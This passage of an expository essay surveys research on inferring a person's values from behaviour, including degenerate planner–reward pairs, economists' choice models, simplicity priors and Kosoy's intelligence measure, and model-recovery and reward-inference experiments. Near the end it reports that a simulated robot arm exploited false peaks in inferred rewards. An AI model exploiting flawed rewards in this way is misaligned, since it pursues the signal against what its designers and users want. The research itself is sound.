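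A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich with it instead of stabbing themselves, and argued that this one observation rules out the reversed reward function. Armstrong answered that very little information is enough to exclude any particular reward function, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. The sandwich alone does not exclude even the reversed one, because a person who wanted to be stabbed and had a reversed planner would also have made a sandwich. The commenter was assuming that nobody plans like that. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann think people share enough of these to judge one another's motives fairly consistently.

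### Ambiguities that do less harm

Researchers had noticed before 2017 that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but they mostly considered milder forms of the problem. Rescaling all the rewards, or adding a constant to each, doesn't change a person's preferences, so someone who wants to help that person doesn't need to know which version is right.

Another kind of ambiguity arises because a person's surroundings limit their choices. A cyclist who always takes the river path may love the river or may hate the hill on the only other road. If the council opens a flat road inland, the cyclist's next few trips will show which. When the observer knows that the cyclist always takes the route that best fits their values, enough changes of this sort can remove the ambiguity completely.

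Observing the cyclist in new situations can't remove the ambiguity between compatible pairs of planner and reward function. A policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense already includes what the cyclist would do if the inland road opened, and the indifferent, greedy and reversed pairs all produce that same policy.

### What economists assume

Economists have studied problems like the cyclist's since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews their methods alongside those of computer scientists. In the economists' standard model, people maximise their expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Each option also has temporary attractions or drawbacks that the person can see but the observer can't. If these hidden terms follow a certain bell-like distribution, the choice probabilities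 have the same form as those of a Boltzmann-rational person.

The Boltzmann-rational account and the economists' account use the same formula but interpret it differently. Suppose the donor refuses one morning in ten. On the first account, the refusal is an error. On the second, the donor had a good reason that morning, such as having no coins. For a single choice like this one, both accounts give the same probabilities, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. Yet a friend who accepted the first account would try to prevent the refusals, while one who accepted the second would not interfere. Neither account is degenerate, so excluding degenerate planners would not solve the problem.

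Even with the planner settled, a great deal stays open. By Rawat and Rust's count, a policy for 10 situations with 3 actions each consists of 20 free numbers, while the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together make up 321. Taking the hidden terms to have a standard size, choice probabilities fix only the differences in total value between actions:

ln[π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

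Economists obtain the rest by assumption. Every row of the table takes it for granted that people maximise expected reward as the model describes.

| Further assumption | What choices then determine | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| None | Differences in total value between the actions in each situation | Rewards, beliefs and the discount factor |
| The person's beliefs are correct, and the observer knows the discount factor | Rewards, apart from one number for each situation | Those numbers |
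| The same, and the observer knows the reward of one action in each situation | All the other rewards | Nothing |
| The same as in the second row, and the observer sees the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences | Rewards, apart from a single constant | The constant |
| The observer knows the rewards, and the beliefs have a simple form | The person's beliefs | Nothing, if the form is simple enough |

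The free numbers in the second row do not affect any prediction until circumstances change. If r is the true reward function, β the discount factor and h any function that gives each situation a number, then

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

predicts exactly the same behaviour, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′. One reward function of this form is simply ln π(a | s), the logarithm of how often the person does each thing. It resembles the greedy pair, since it rewards people for doing what they usually do.

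The generous donor at the corner shows how two sets of rewards can fit the same behaviour but give different predictions when the situation changes. Giving is worth 1, walking past is worth 0, and the detour that avoids the collector is worth −0.5. In the economists' model, a donor who expects to have momentary reasons for or against a gift values the collector's street at ln(e¹ + e⁰), or 1.31, and takes the detour on 14 per cent of mornings. The logarithmic rewards reproduce this behaviour exactly, but they rate the detour itself as 1.81 worse than the street because they include the lost chance to give. If the collector leaves and the street leads straight to the office, the true rewards imply a detour on 38 per cent of mornings, while the logarithmic rewards still imply 14 per cent.

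*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is typical of the standard planners. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the inferred rewards in the environment where the person produced the behaviour. If the consequences of actions or the discount factor change at all, some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour are as far apart as the paper's measure allows. This is a worst case, and the reward function an observer actually chooses may be much closer to the truth.

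A more realistic model of how people plan can make this problem worse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers people who discount hyperbolically, and so may give in to temptations they had planned to resist. Their behaviour generally does not contain enough information to work out the best policy.

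The economists' remedies work when the extra assumption is credible. In a study of people who read serial fiction online, the researchers assumed that readers get zero reward from a story after giving it up, which let them determine the other rewards. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but the inferred rewards are wrong. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so the researchers in another study took the rewards as known and inferred the players' beliefs from their serves. They concluded that players misjudge how the direction of a serve affects their chances, which they could not have done without first being sure what the players wanted.

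Rawat and Rust call the assumption that people have correct beliefs strong and sometimes dubious. They also note that people are not perfect optimisers, since computers now beat every human at chess and Go, and that economists have done little to infer the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly. It is hard to tell whether someone chose badly because they could not work out the best option or because they believed something false.

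The best evidence for the economists' approach comes from field experiments in which researchers fitted a model to the control group and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. Such success supports the model's implied policy, including its predictions for new circumstances, but it doesn't favour the model's rewards over their negatives, because negating both the planner and the rewards would have left the predictions unchanged.

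## Whether another measure of simplicity could separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair that fits a person's behaviour, but only conjectured that the sensible pair is longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, argues that the conjecture may be false, in which case a preference for short descriptions could still pick out the sensible pair. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of intelligent agents, proposes a different way of using simplicity.

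### The laws of physics as a test case

Kokotajlo first replies that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer explains people's behavior by combining a planner with a reward function. If L stands for the laws, C for the initial conditions and E for everything that ever happens, then L(C) = E, which has the same form as p(R) = π.

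This equation also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be a void and the laws an instruction to produce E, or the initial conditions could be the complete list of events and the laws could do nothing. Anyone with the shortest description of the universe could build either solution by adding a few symbols. The arguments for the conjecture also apply here, since the real laws and conditions are complicated, contain information that a list of events lacks, and physicists have failed to find them for centuries. Yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

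The degenerate laws would mislead anyone who asked what would have happened otherwise. Kokotajlo's example is whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. If the laws are just a list of events, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so they imply that posting the codes would have been harmless.

Two commenters objected that prediction does not require the division. A physicist who only wants to predict E can use a degenerate pair, and so can someone who only wants to predict a person. But someone who wants to help that person needs R itself. Kokotajlo answered that scientists also need their division, for questions like the one about launch codes.

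That is true, but physicists have evidence about the division that observers of people lack. As another commenter pointed out, the history of the universe contains countless examples of the same laws acting on different states. A person gives an observer only one policy, and nobody sees the reward function that produced it. To learn a planner as physicists learn laws, an observer would have to watch it work on several known reward functions. So the analogy shows that simplicity can be useful even when short degenerate explanations exist, but it gives little reason to expect simplicity to work for values.

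### Whether the sensible pair is the shortest route

Kokotajlo's second reply, which he calls the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, is that the sensible pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy. If so, the shortest description of any degenerate pair contains the sensible pair. For example, "The donor follows this policy, whatever the rewards" has to specify the policy, and the shortest way to do that would be to describe what the donor wants and how the donor pursues it.

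If turning that policy into a planner that ignores rewards takes 20 extra bits, the description-length prior favours the sensible pair over the indifferent one by about a million to one. A preference this strong is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

Kokotajlo adds that an object with more information need not have a longer description. The phrase "20 digits of 9's" contains information about English spelling that the number lacks, but is shorter than the number written out.

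Armstrong replied that the extra information in a sensible pair, the size of each mistake, takes more to describe, because the pair's description must be at least as long as the shortest description of the behaviour and the mistakes together. He compared this with two compressed files. If one unpacks into a picture and the other into the same picture plus a complicated, unrelated one, the second file has to be larger.

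Let K stand for description length and b for the sizes of the person's mistakes. Ignoring small terms, Armstrong's point is that

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) + K(b | π\*),

where π\* is the shortest program for the policy and the last term is the number of bits needed to get from that program to the mistakes. But that term is exactly what they disagree about. It is small if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right, but could be very large if the shortest program is, say, a simulation of the person's neurons.

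Kokotajlo and Armstrong have not settled the question. Kokotajlo said Armstrong was assuming the conclusion. Armstrong granted that a simple route from policy to mistakes might exist, but thought anyone who believed in one should produce it.

One commenter objected to Kokotajlo that many ways of dividing a policy into planner and reward are roughly as complex as the correct one, and that if there are N of them, the correct one has only about a 1/N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity is not the same complexity. Adding a pointless twist to a theory always makes it a little longer, so a search for the shortest theory will not select the altered version.

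This works against variants made by adding to the correct account, but not against accounts that draw the line between wants and mistakes somewhere else. "Wants to give, but forgets when hurried" and "wants to give, except when hurried" are about equally long, and neither is a modified copy of the other. Whether a friend should remind the donor would then be decided by a difference of a few bits in length, which may depend on the language used to write the accounts.

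Kokotajlo has a similar doubt about his own hypothesis. He expects better theories of the mind to describe many components that will not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People will then have to argue about which components an AI system should respect and which it should improve on. He concludes that simplicity is probably insufficient, though he thinks Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments are only very weak evidence for this.

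### The negated pair, and what it costs to exclude the rest

Armstrong's other answer is that the negative of the sensible pair is almost as short, which does not depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo objected that every theory has a similar counterpart, made by two changes that cancel out, so the argument would count against Occam's razor in every case.

In physics such doubles are as harmless as the invisible angels, but with values, choosing the wrong one reverses the advice. It is also unclear whether the sensible pair is shorter. A program that looks for the highest reward is about as long as one that looks for the lowest cost, and engineers often state problems in terms of costs. If the shortest description of the donor contained a list of costs, someone who mistook them for rewards would get the donor's values backwards.

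An observer can prevent this by assuming that people generally move towards what they want. The assumption takes about one bit to state and almost everyone would accept it, but it doesn't come from the donor's behaviour.

Armstrong accepts that exclusions like this require little information at first, and estimates that two bits would remove all three standard degenerate pairs. But he expects others, nearly as bad, to take their place. Observers would have to keep adding information until only sensible pairs remained, and by then they would in effect have specified the answer themselves.

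Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how this happens. The indifferent pair puts all the complexity into the planner, while the greedy and reversed pairs put it all into the reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but an observer can meet that requirement by dividing all situations into two groups and using the indifferent pair for one and the greedy pair for the other. The donor might then follow a routine without wanting anything on weekdays, and love the routine for its own sake at weekends.

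The example does not show that the process must go on until nothing is left to infer. Nobody has worked out how many bits of exclusions would be enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would let observers learn the rest from data.

### The donor who cares and the donor who wants to be seen to care

Kokotajlo also considers a case in which people do seem to infer values from simplicity. Someone gives to the poor, but only in small amounts, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. One explanation is that this person wants the poor to be better off, with an extra clause for each of those three limits. Another is that the person wants their peers, and themselves, to believe that they care. Kokotajlo supposes that both explanations fit the behaviour equally well and that the second is much simpler.

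An observer who concludes that the person doesn't really care is using something like Occam's razor. Someone who finds the first explanation more accurate, despite its length, would see this as a case where the razor fails. Kokotajlo leans towards concluding that the person doesn't really care, but says he could be persuaded otherwise.

If each of the three clauses takes 8 bits, the prior favours the person who wants to be seen to care by about 17 million to one. But this figure depends heavily on how much else the observer has to explain. Suppose the same person pays bills late, sees a dentist only when somebody mentions it, and buys insurance without comparing prices. Any description of how this person plans must then include putting things off, relying on reminders and not shopping around. The same habits would explain giving too little, giving mostly in company and choosing charities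 badly, so the three clauses would add almost no bits and most of the prior's preference would disappear.

Both explanations also assume that the person mostly pursues what they want. The indifferent pair, under which the person wants nothing, is not among the candidates. Simplicity may well help an observer choose between two such explanations, but only after a normative assumption has excluded the others.

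### Counting time as well as length

Kokotajlo doubts that description length alone is the right measure of simplicity. A short program could simulate a universe with simple laws until its inhabitants happened to write out a person's entire policy, and then copy it down. This might be the shortest way to generate the policy, but it would take an extremely long time, and we would learn nothing from it about what the person wants. He suggests a speed prior, which also penalises slow programs, as a more natural choice for finite minds.

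Armstrong and Mindermann considered two other measures of simplicity. One adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither penalises the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy because its planner never uses the rewards.

The greedy pair seems more vulnerable. Its planner checks the reward of every available action, and it has to run the policy for each check. If the policy needs 1,000 steps for a decision among eight actions, the greedy pair needs about 8,000. That adds only 3 bits under the logarithmic measure, but 7,000 under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra steps by letting the planner read the program that computes the rewards. When the planner detects a program that rewards whatever the policy does, it runs the policy once and copies the result. They sketch a proof that the greedy and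 reversed pairs then need little more computation than the policy itself.

Kokotajlo again replies that the sensible pair might still be the simplest. A speed prior would remove the flaming letters, but it could also count against explanations that involve goals, because working out what to do takes longer than following a habit. Someone who has walked home the same way for twenty years no longer plans the route, and the fastest description of the walk may be a list of turns.

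### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy lets the goal vary and compares each goal's complexity with that of the behaviour needed to serve it, rather than looking for the shortest planner–reward pair. Marcus Hutter's older measure of intelligence scores an agent by how much observable reward it collects in many environments. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, an online essay, points out that this fixes the goal in advance and so overlooks agents that are good at achieving something else.

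In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀, ζ) + g.

U gives a value to a whole history of actions and observations, like a reward function added up over time. The prior ζ represents the agent's beliefs about the world, and "at least as well" means that the expected value of U under those beliefs is at least as high. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ζ from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple environments. It penalises strange beliefs invented to make the behaviour look sensible.

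C measures complexity by combining the length of a program with the time and memory needed to run it and to prepare it for running. Kosoy compares this preparation to training. C uses the logarithms of the times, so searching through all combinations of n bits adds about as much to C as making the program n bits longer.

Suppose someone with a map always walks home by the shortest route. The town has 200 corners with four roads at each, so listing which road to take at each corner takes 400 bits. A program that finds the route takes 160 bits: 30 to specify where home is, 120 for the search method and 10 for the running time. If the walker's beliefs are ordinary enough to add no complexity, the score for any proposed goal is the complexity of the simplest policy that serves it as well as the walker does, minus the complexity of the goal.

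| Proposed goal | Bits to state the goal | Bits for the cheapest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get home by the shortest route | 30 | 160 | 130 |
| Make exactly these turns | 165 | 160 | −5 |
| Nothing matters | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stay as far from home as possible | 31 | 5 | −26 |

The greedy pair's reward function rewards the walker for making exactly these turns. Specifying the turns takes at least 160 bits, and attaching the reward takes a few more. The walker's own policy also takes 160 bits and achieves this goal perfectly, so the score cannot rise above about zero. The same holds for any policy, because a reward function that merely encodes a policy is about as complex as the policy.

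A critic objected that anyone can turn a policy into a reward for following it while adding very little complexity. Kosoy agreed, and answered that this is why such rewards fail. A goal gets a high score only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it calls for, as "get home" is. A goal under which nothing matters can't score high either, because every policy does equally well, including "always go straight on", which takes only 5 bits to describe.

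The last row is the most surprising, because neither marginal likelihood nor description length could reliably separate a reward function from its negative. On Kosoy's measure the negative scores badly, since someone who never moved would stay further from home than the walker does. But this result depends on the words "at least as well" in the definition. If they were replaced with "at least as badly", the score would measure how hard it is to frustrate a goal so thoroughly, and "stay as far from home as possible" would score about 130. Kosoy's measure therefore rests on the assumption that agents are good at getting what they want. This is reasonable, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need.

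### How this differs from marginal likelihood

A hypothesis has a high marginal likelihood if it makes the observed behaviour probable. Kosoy's score depends on how hard it would be to achieve the hypothesised goal equally well by simpler means. For someone who always goes straight on, "likes going straight on" gives the behaviour a probability of 1, so no hypothesis can have a higher marginal likelihood. Its score on Kosoy's measure is close to zero, because a 5-bit policy can match the behaviour and stating the goal also takes about 5 bits.

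The measures can also disagree about goals that both call for difficult behaviour. Suppose the walker comes to 20 forks where both roads are equally short, and always takes the one with more shops. "Get home by the shortest route" leaves each choice to chance, which gives the record a probability of about one in a million. "Get home by the shortest route, past shops where possible" gives it a probability of 1. If the second goal takes 10 more bits to state, the posterior odds still favour it by about 1,000 to 1.

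The two goals tie on Kosoy's measure at 130 each, because the mention of shops adds 10 bits to both the goal and the simplest policy that serves it. A helper who wanted to know whether the walker likes shops would learn more from the marginal likelihood.

The score is not a probability either, so a lead of 10 bits does not make one goal a thousand times more probable than another. An observer therefore could not use these scores to average over reward functions in the way Ramachandran and Amir recommend. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 account of her research programme, Kosoy describes a variant that replaces the simplest rival policy with the chance that a randomly generated policy would do as well. She does not know whether the variant always gives about the same result as the original.

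### Whether the goal is unique

A high score would be of limited use to a helper if the same behaviour could achieve it for conflicting goals. Kosoy conjectured that this cannot happen with sufficiently intelligent agents. Specifically, for any utility function U, prior and small margin of error, there is some level g such that if a policy scores at least g for both U and a second goal, the best policy for the second goal is within that margin of the best for U. A helper could then act on either goal with almost equally good results. She presented this as opposed to Armstrong's claim that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone.

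One critic replied that the conjecture would not let anyone infer the utility function, because two different functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the objection misses the aim, which is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal. This is trivial for someone who already acts perfectly, since copying them is enough. She hoped for results about people who do as well as they can with limited computing power, and about how a helper with more of it could do better on their behalf. She added that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might work.

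*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains another version, about an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It says that if the agent's policy is ideal for two utility functions, those functions must agree near any given history, apart from their scale and a constant. Kosoy has since marked this as false too, after a reader asked whether one could change the utilities of outcomes far from anything the agent does and she saw that one could. If the walker never goes to the harbour, setting the value of everything that happens there to zero doesn't affect the policy.

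Kosoy suggested several repairs, such as requiring utility to depend on the agent's observations and not its actions. A commenter then described two utility functions of that kind that both reward an agent for putting off a bad observation. After k good observations in a row, one is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and the other 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. The same policy can be best for both, but neither function is a rescaling of the other. That policy is very simple, so it would not have the infinite score that Kosoy's setting requires. The commenter suspects that the problem would remain in that setting but has no example.

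These counterexamples matter to a helper with new options, though they might not matter to someone who will only ever do what the walker would do. For example, a friend with a boat would want to know what the walker would think of the harbour, and the walker's policy doesn't determine the answer.

Another reader pointed out that a powerful optimiser could get a low score if only length counts. A general planning method can be quite short. In the example it accounts for 130 of the policy's 160 bits, and a much more powerful planner might take only a few more, because a few symbols can specify an enormous amount of computation. Kosoy agreed and said that the version based on length alone is a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computation, as her original definition does.

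### Related measures

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, another online essay, proposes a similar measure called *telos*. It is roughly the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function for which that behaviour is optimal. A utility function that values all outcomes equally would make every behaviour optimal, so the essay adds to the utility function's complexity the number of bits needed to pick out the actual behaviour from the other optimal ones. A machine that does whatever it takes to make paperclips has a very high telos, and a pocket calculator has almost none.

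The essay places people somewhere in between. It suggests that human behaviour is largely a collection of evolved responses, so even the simplest utility function would not be much shorter than a list of them. This is a guess, and the definition exaggerates the effect because it requires the behaviour to be optimal, so every mistake has to be counted as part of the goal. Kosoy's definition is less strict because rival policies only have to match what the person achieves.

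*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that is easier to calculate. Like *Agents and Devices*, it measures how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal, but it works with any variables in a causal model and may be able to use neural networks to search for utility functions. It derives its model of behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy, which in reward inference usually leads to the Boltzmann-rational planner. Choosing a planner in advance makes the calculation practical, but it also means the measure cannot show whether that planner is right.

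### People are a long way from the limit

Kosoy's measure doesn't help with the forgetful donor, who would like to give every morning but gives on only 45 per cent of them. "Always give" is a simple policy that serves the donor's goal better than the donor does. If the policy takes 5 bits and the goal takes 10, the goal scores 5 − 10 = −5. The goal "keep the money" scores no better, because "never give" is just as simple a policy. A goal can score well only if no simple policy serves it as well as the donor does, so we would have to apply the measure to much more of the donor's life than ten or a thousand mornings.

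A larger record includes systematic mistakes. Suppose the walker sets out to go straight home but gives in and stops at a bakery every evening, then regrets it. The goal "home by way of the bakery" takes 40 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that achieves it as well as the walker does takes 170, so it scores 130. The detour is so long that a 60-bit policy of heading in the general direction of home would get the walker there just as soon. "Home by the shortest route", which takes 30 bits, therefore scores only 30. The bakery goal scores higher whether the walker enjoys the visits or is ashamed of them.

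*PreDCA* describes Kosoy's plan for an AI system that would infer and pursue its user's values in this way. A commenter similarly worries that the utility function the system extracts from the flawed workings of a human brain would be coherent, but might not be the one people would hold if they were much smarter.

Kosoy recognises the difficulty with imperfect agents. She writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that an observer could presumably infer a utility function exactly only as g goes to infinity, when the agent already acts perfectly and needs no help. At any finite g, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the helper's gains from better planning. She proposes giving the helper more computing power than the person has, but she has not proved that the gains would outweigh the errors.

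Some critics say that people do not have utility functions. She replies that asking whether an AI system is good for us already presupposes that we have fairly well-defined values. Similarly, astronomers talk about the sun's centre of mass without being able to say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She would start with the simplest model, which treats a person as a single agent, and extend it only if it clearly fails.

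That is a sensible way to do research, but an astronomer can estimate how much the vagueness of the sun's edge affects its centre of mass, and nobody has an equivalent estimate for people. Making one would require knowing how high a person's g is and how far wrong the inferred goal could be at that level. Even to calculate g, an observer would need to know the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and to decide where the person begins and ends. Kosoy asks, for example, whether someone's inner monologue is part of their behaviour.

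## What tests with known answers show, and what can be added to behaviour

Researchers can test a method for inferring values even though they can't check its conclusions about a real person against the truth. In a *model recovery* test, they program artificial choosers with known values and biases, apply a scoring method to the resulting choices, and count how often it picks the hypothesis used to generate them.

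### Recovering models of patience

*Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models* (Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind, in which simulated people chose between money now and more money later, such as 10 dollars today or 20 in five weeks. They answered a 27-question form that researchers use to study impulsiveness and addiction.

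They compared three models. The hyperbolic model, which explained Alice's stop at the doughnut shop, divides an amount by 1 + kt if it arrives after a delay of t. The hyperboloid model raises kt to a power, s, which lets it describe people who hardly distinguish one long delay from another. If s is 1, it is the same as the hyperbolic model. In the direct difference model, people compare the amounts with each other and the delays with each other, then weigh the two differences, rather than valuing each option separately.

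Kvam and colleagues simulated 100,000 choosers for each model, drawing their parameters from a prior. They trained a neural network on most of these choosers to identify which model had produced a set of answers. A network that does this as well as possible gives each model its posterior probability, so when the models are equally common, the model it rates most probable is the one with the highest marginal likelihood.

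| Method | Right model identified |
|---|---|
| Network approximating the posterior | 70 per cent |
| WAIC | 51 per cent |
| DIC | 47 per cent |
| Best fit | 41 per cent |
| BIC | 37 per cent |
| Guessing | 33 per cent |

WAIC and DIC estimate how well a model would predict new data. BIC is a common approximation to the marginal likelihood that replaces the Occam factor with a fixed penalty for each parameter, and so ignores the parameter prior. BIC selected the hyperbolic model, which has the fewest parameters, far too often. It gave nearly every model a probability close to 0 or 100 per cent, although it did little better than guessing.

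The network's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated choosers were drawn from exactly the priors it had learned. No method can then beat picking the model with the highest posterior probability. The 70 per cent is therefore mostly a measure of how well 27 answers can identify the right model when the priors are exactly correct. When Kvam and colleagues gave each chooser between 20 and 200 varied questions, some with a delay on both options, a similar network was right 96 per cent of the time.

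The network classified about 64 per cent of real people as hyperbolic, whereas earlier studies had tended to favour the other two models. Kvam and colleagues suggest that having so few answers naturally favours a simpler model. But in the simulations, the same network classified only 19 per cent of choosers as hyperbolic when a third of them were, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The priors may not describe real people well, or real people may follow none of the three models.

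Even the right model may not give reliable values. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* tested 11 such models and found that some recovered the simulated parameters very well and others very poorly. Estimates for the same real person also changed depending on which set of questions the person was asked.

### The wrong kind of noise

*Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons* (Zilker, 2022) examines what happens when the observer has the wrong account of people's mistakes. The choosers decided between a gamble and a safe amount. Under *expected utility theory*, they weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Under *prospect theory*, they first distort the probabilities, so that with Zilker's settings a 5 per cent chance counts as about 13 per cent and an 80 per cent chance as about 61 per cent. Expected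 utility is the special case with no distortion.

Zilker simulated 240 sets of 10,000 choices. Some choosers were Boltzmann-rational. Others had a fixed error rate and picked the worse option one time in ten, however much worse it was. Zilker then calculated Bayes factors under these two accounts of error and others. The table gives the median results for five combinations.

| Simulated choosers | Errors assumed by the observer | Bayes factor |
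|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational | 25 to 1 for expected utility |
| Prospect theory, Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational | about 10¹⁵ to 1 for prospect theory |
| Expected utility, fixed error rate | Boltzmann-rational | about 10¹⁵ to 1 for prospect theory |
| Expected utility, fixed error rate | Fixed error rate | 2.7 to 1 for expected utility |
| Prospect theory, fixed error rate | Fixed error rate | 2.8 to 1 for expected utility |

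The third row is worrying because the observer would be practically certain that these people distorted probabilities, when they did not distort them at all. A Boltzmann-rational person who barely prefers one option chooses almost at random, but these people still took the better option nine times in ten. Prospect theory has an extra parameter that brings it closer to this pattern.

Zilker does not consider this a failure, because a Bayes factor compares complete hypotheses, including their accounts of error, and here both were wrong. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but an observer who then tried to correct the person's view of risk would be correcting a bias that didn't exist.

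The last two rows show a different problem. Zilker deliberately chose gambles on which both theories favour the same option and differ only in how strongly. With a fixed error rate, the strength of a preference has no effect on behaviour, so the theories make identical predictions and the small lead for expected utility comes only from its Occam factor. The same comparison was more informative with randomly chosen gambles. So many results cluster at odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 that the figure probably reflects the limits of the computation and is best read as "very large".

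*Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* (2026) simulated two groups of people choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and compared how randomly the groups explored. In some circumstances, Bayes factors were likely to mislead even with large samples and large differences between the groups. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* discusses a method by Piray for calculating how much data model comparisons need, which suggested that many earlier studies had too little.

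None of the tests of discounting and gambling included people who hated money and had reversed planners. No method could have told such people apart from the rest.

### Learning biases instead of assuming them

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer both the planner and the rewards from data. They simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned optimally. The others were the Naive and Sophisticated discounters from Evans and colleagues' work, an agent that saw only nearby rewards, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated it. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

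A neural network served as the planner, turning a map and a reward function into a policy. Because the network was differentiable, the researchers could adjust either the planner or the rewards in small steps until the policy matched an agent's behaviour.

They knew that this could not work without assumptions, so they tried two sets. Both assume that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps. The first set also assumes that the observer knows the agent's rewards on some of the maps. The network learned the planner from 7,000 maps with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. The second set instead assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

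To measure success, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and calculated what share of the maximum possible true reward the resulting plan earned. The table averages their results over the six agents of each type.

| Planner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
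| Network, learned with some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learned from scratch with no rewards known | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation, assumed near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the biases gained 7 to 23 percentage points over assuming a planner. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network planned only approximately. For the optimal agent, an exact calculation earned 98.1 per cent, while the learned planners earned 86.9 and 88.5 per cent. The researchers concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning. Their figures support that conclusion only for agents without noise. With noise, the exact calculation earned barely half as much as the planner learned with some known rewards, because it modelled the agents' mistakes wrongly.

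The fifth row matters most for marginal likelihood, because choosing the network that best predicted behaviour would have meant choosing one with useless values. The network that learned from scratch recovered almost nothing about the rewards. Yet on new maps with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network that started near optimal. It also predicted best for every biased agent without noise. It had probably put what it learned into the planner and barely changed the rewards.

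Starting the planner near optimal prevents this. It also distinguishes a reward function from its negative, since an agent that pursues the opposite of what it wants is as far from optimal as possible. Known rewards also distinguish the two, by showing whether the planner seeks or avoids reward. Both remedies assume that the agent has the same biases throughout. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks.

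### Behaviour with the rewards attached

Shah and colleagues trained a network, the planner, to turn rewards into behaviour, then searched for the rewards that made its output match the behaviour they observed. This was an early attempt, and they expected better networks to improve the results. Schwarzer and colleagues later improved them by removing the planner. *Supervised reward inference* trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples that pair behaviour with known rewards. On the same grids, it came close to the maximum score for all twelve kinds of agent.

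Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, or pick up an object and put it somewhere. They used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. A score of 1 means the arm or object reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer to the goal than where it started.

In one test, the demonstrations were only gestures: the arm moved towards the place where the object should go but never picked anything up. Training on the inferred rewards gave a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrator scored zero or less. In another test, the demonstrator circled the wrong place, and the method still scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.78 on picking up and placing. With only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled situations for each, these scores fell to 0.50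 and 0.02. When the labelled situations left gaps, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks that the arm learned to exploit.

As the number of training examples grows, the method's predicted reward provably converges on the average of all the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An extension of Ramachandran and Amir's result shows that planning for this average earns the highest expected reward possible given the behaviour. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples.

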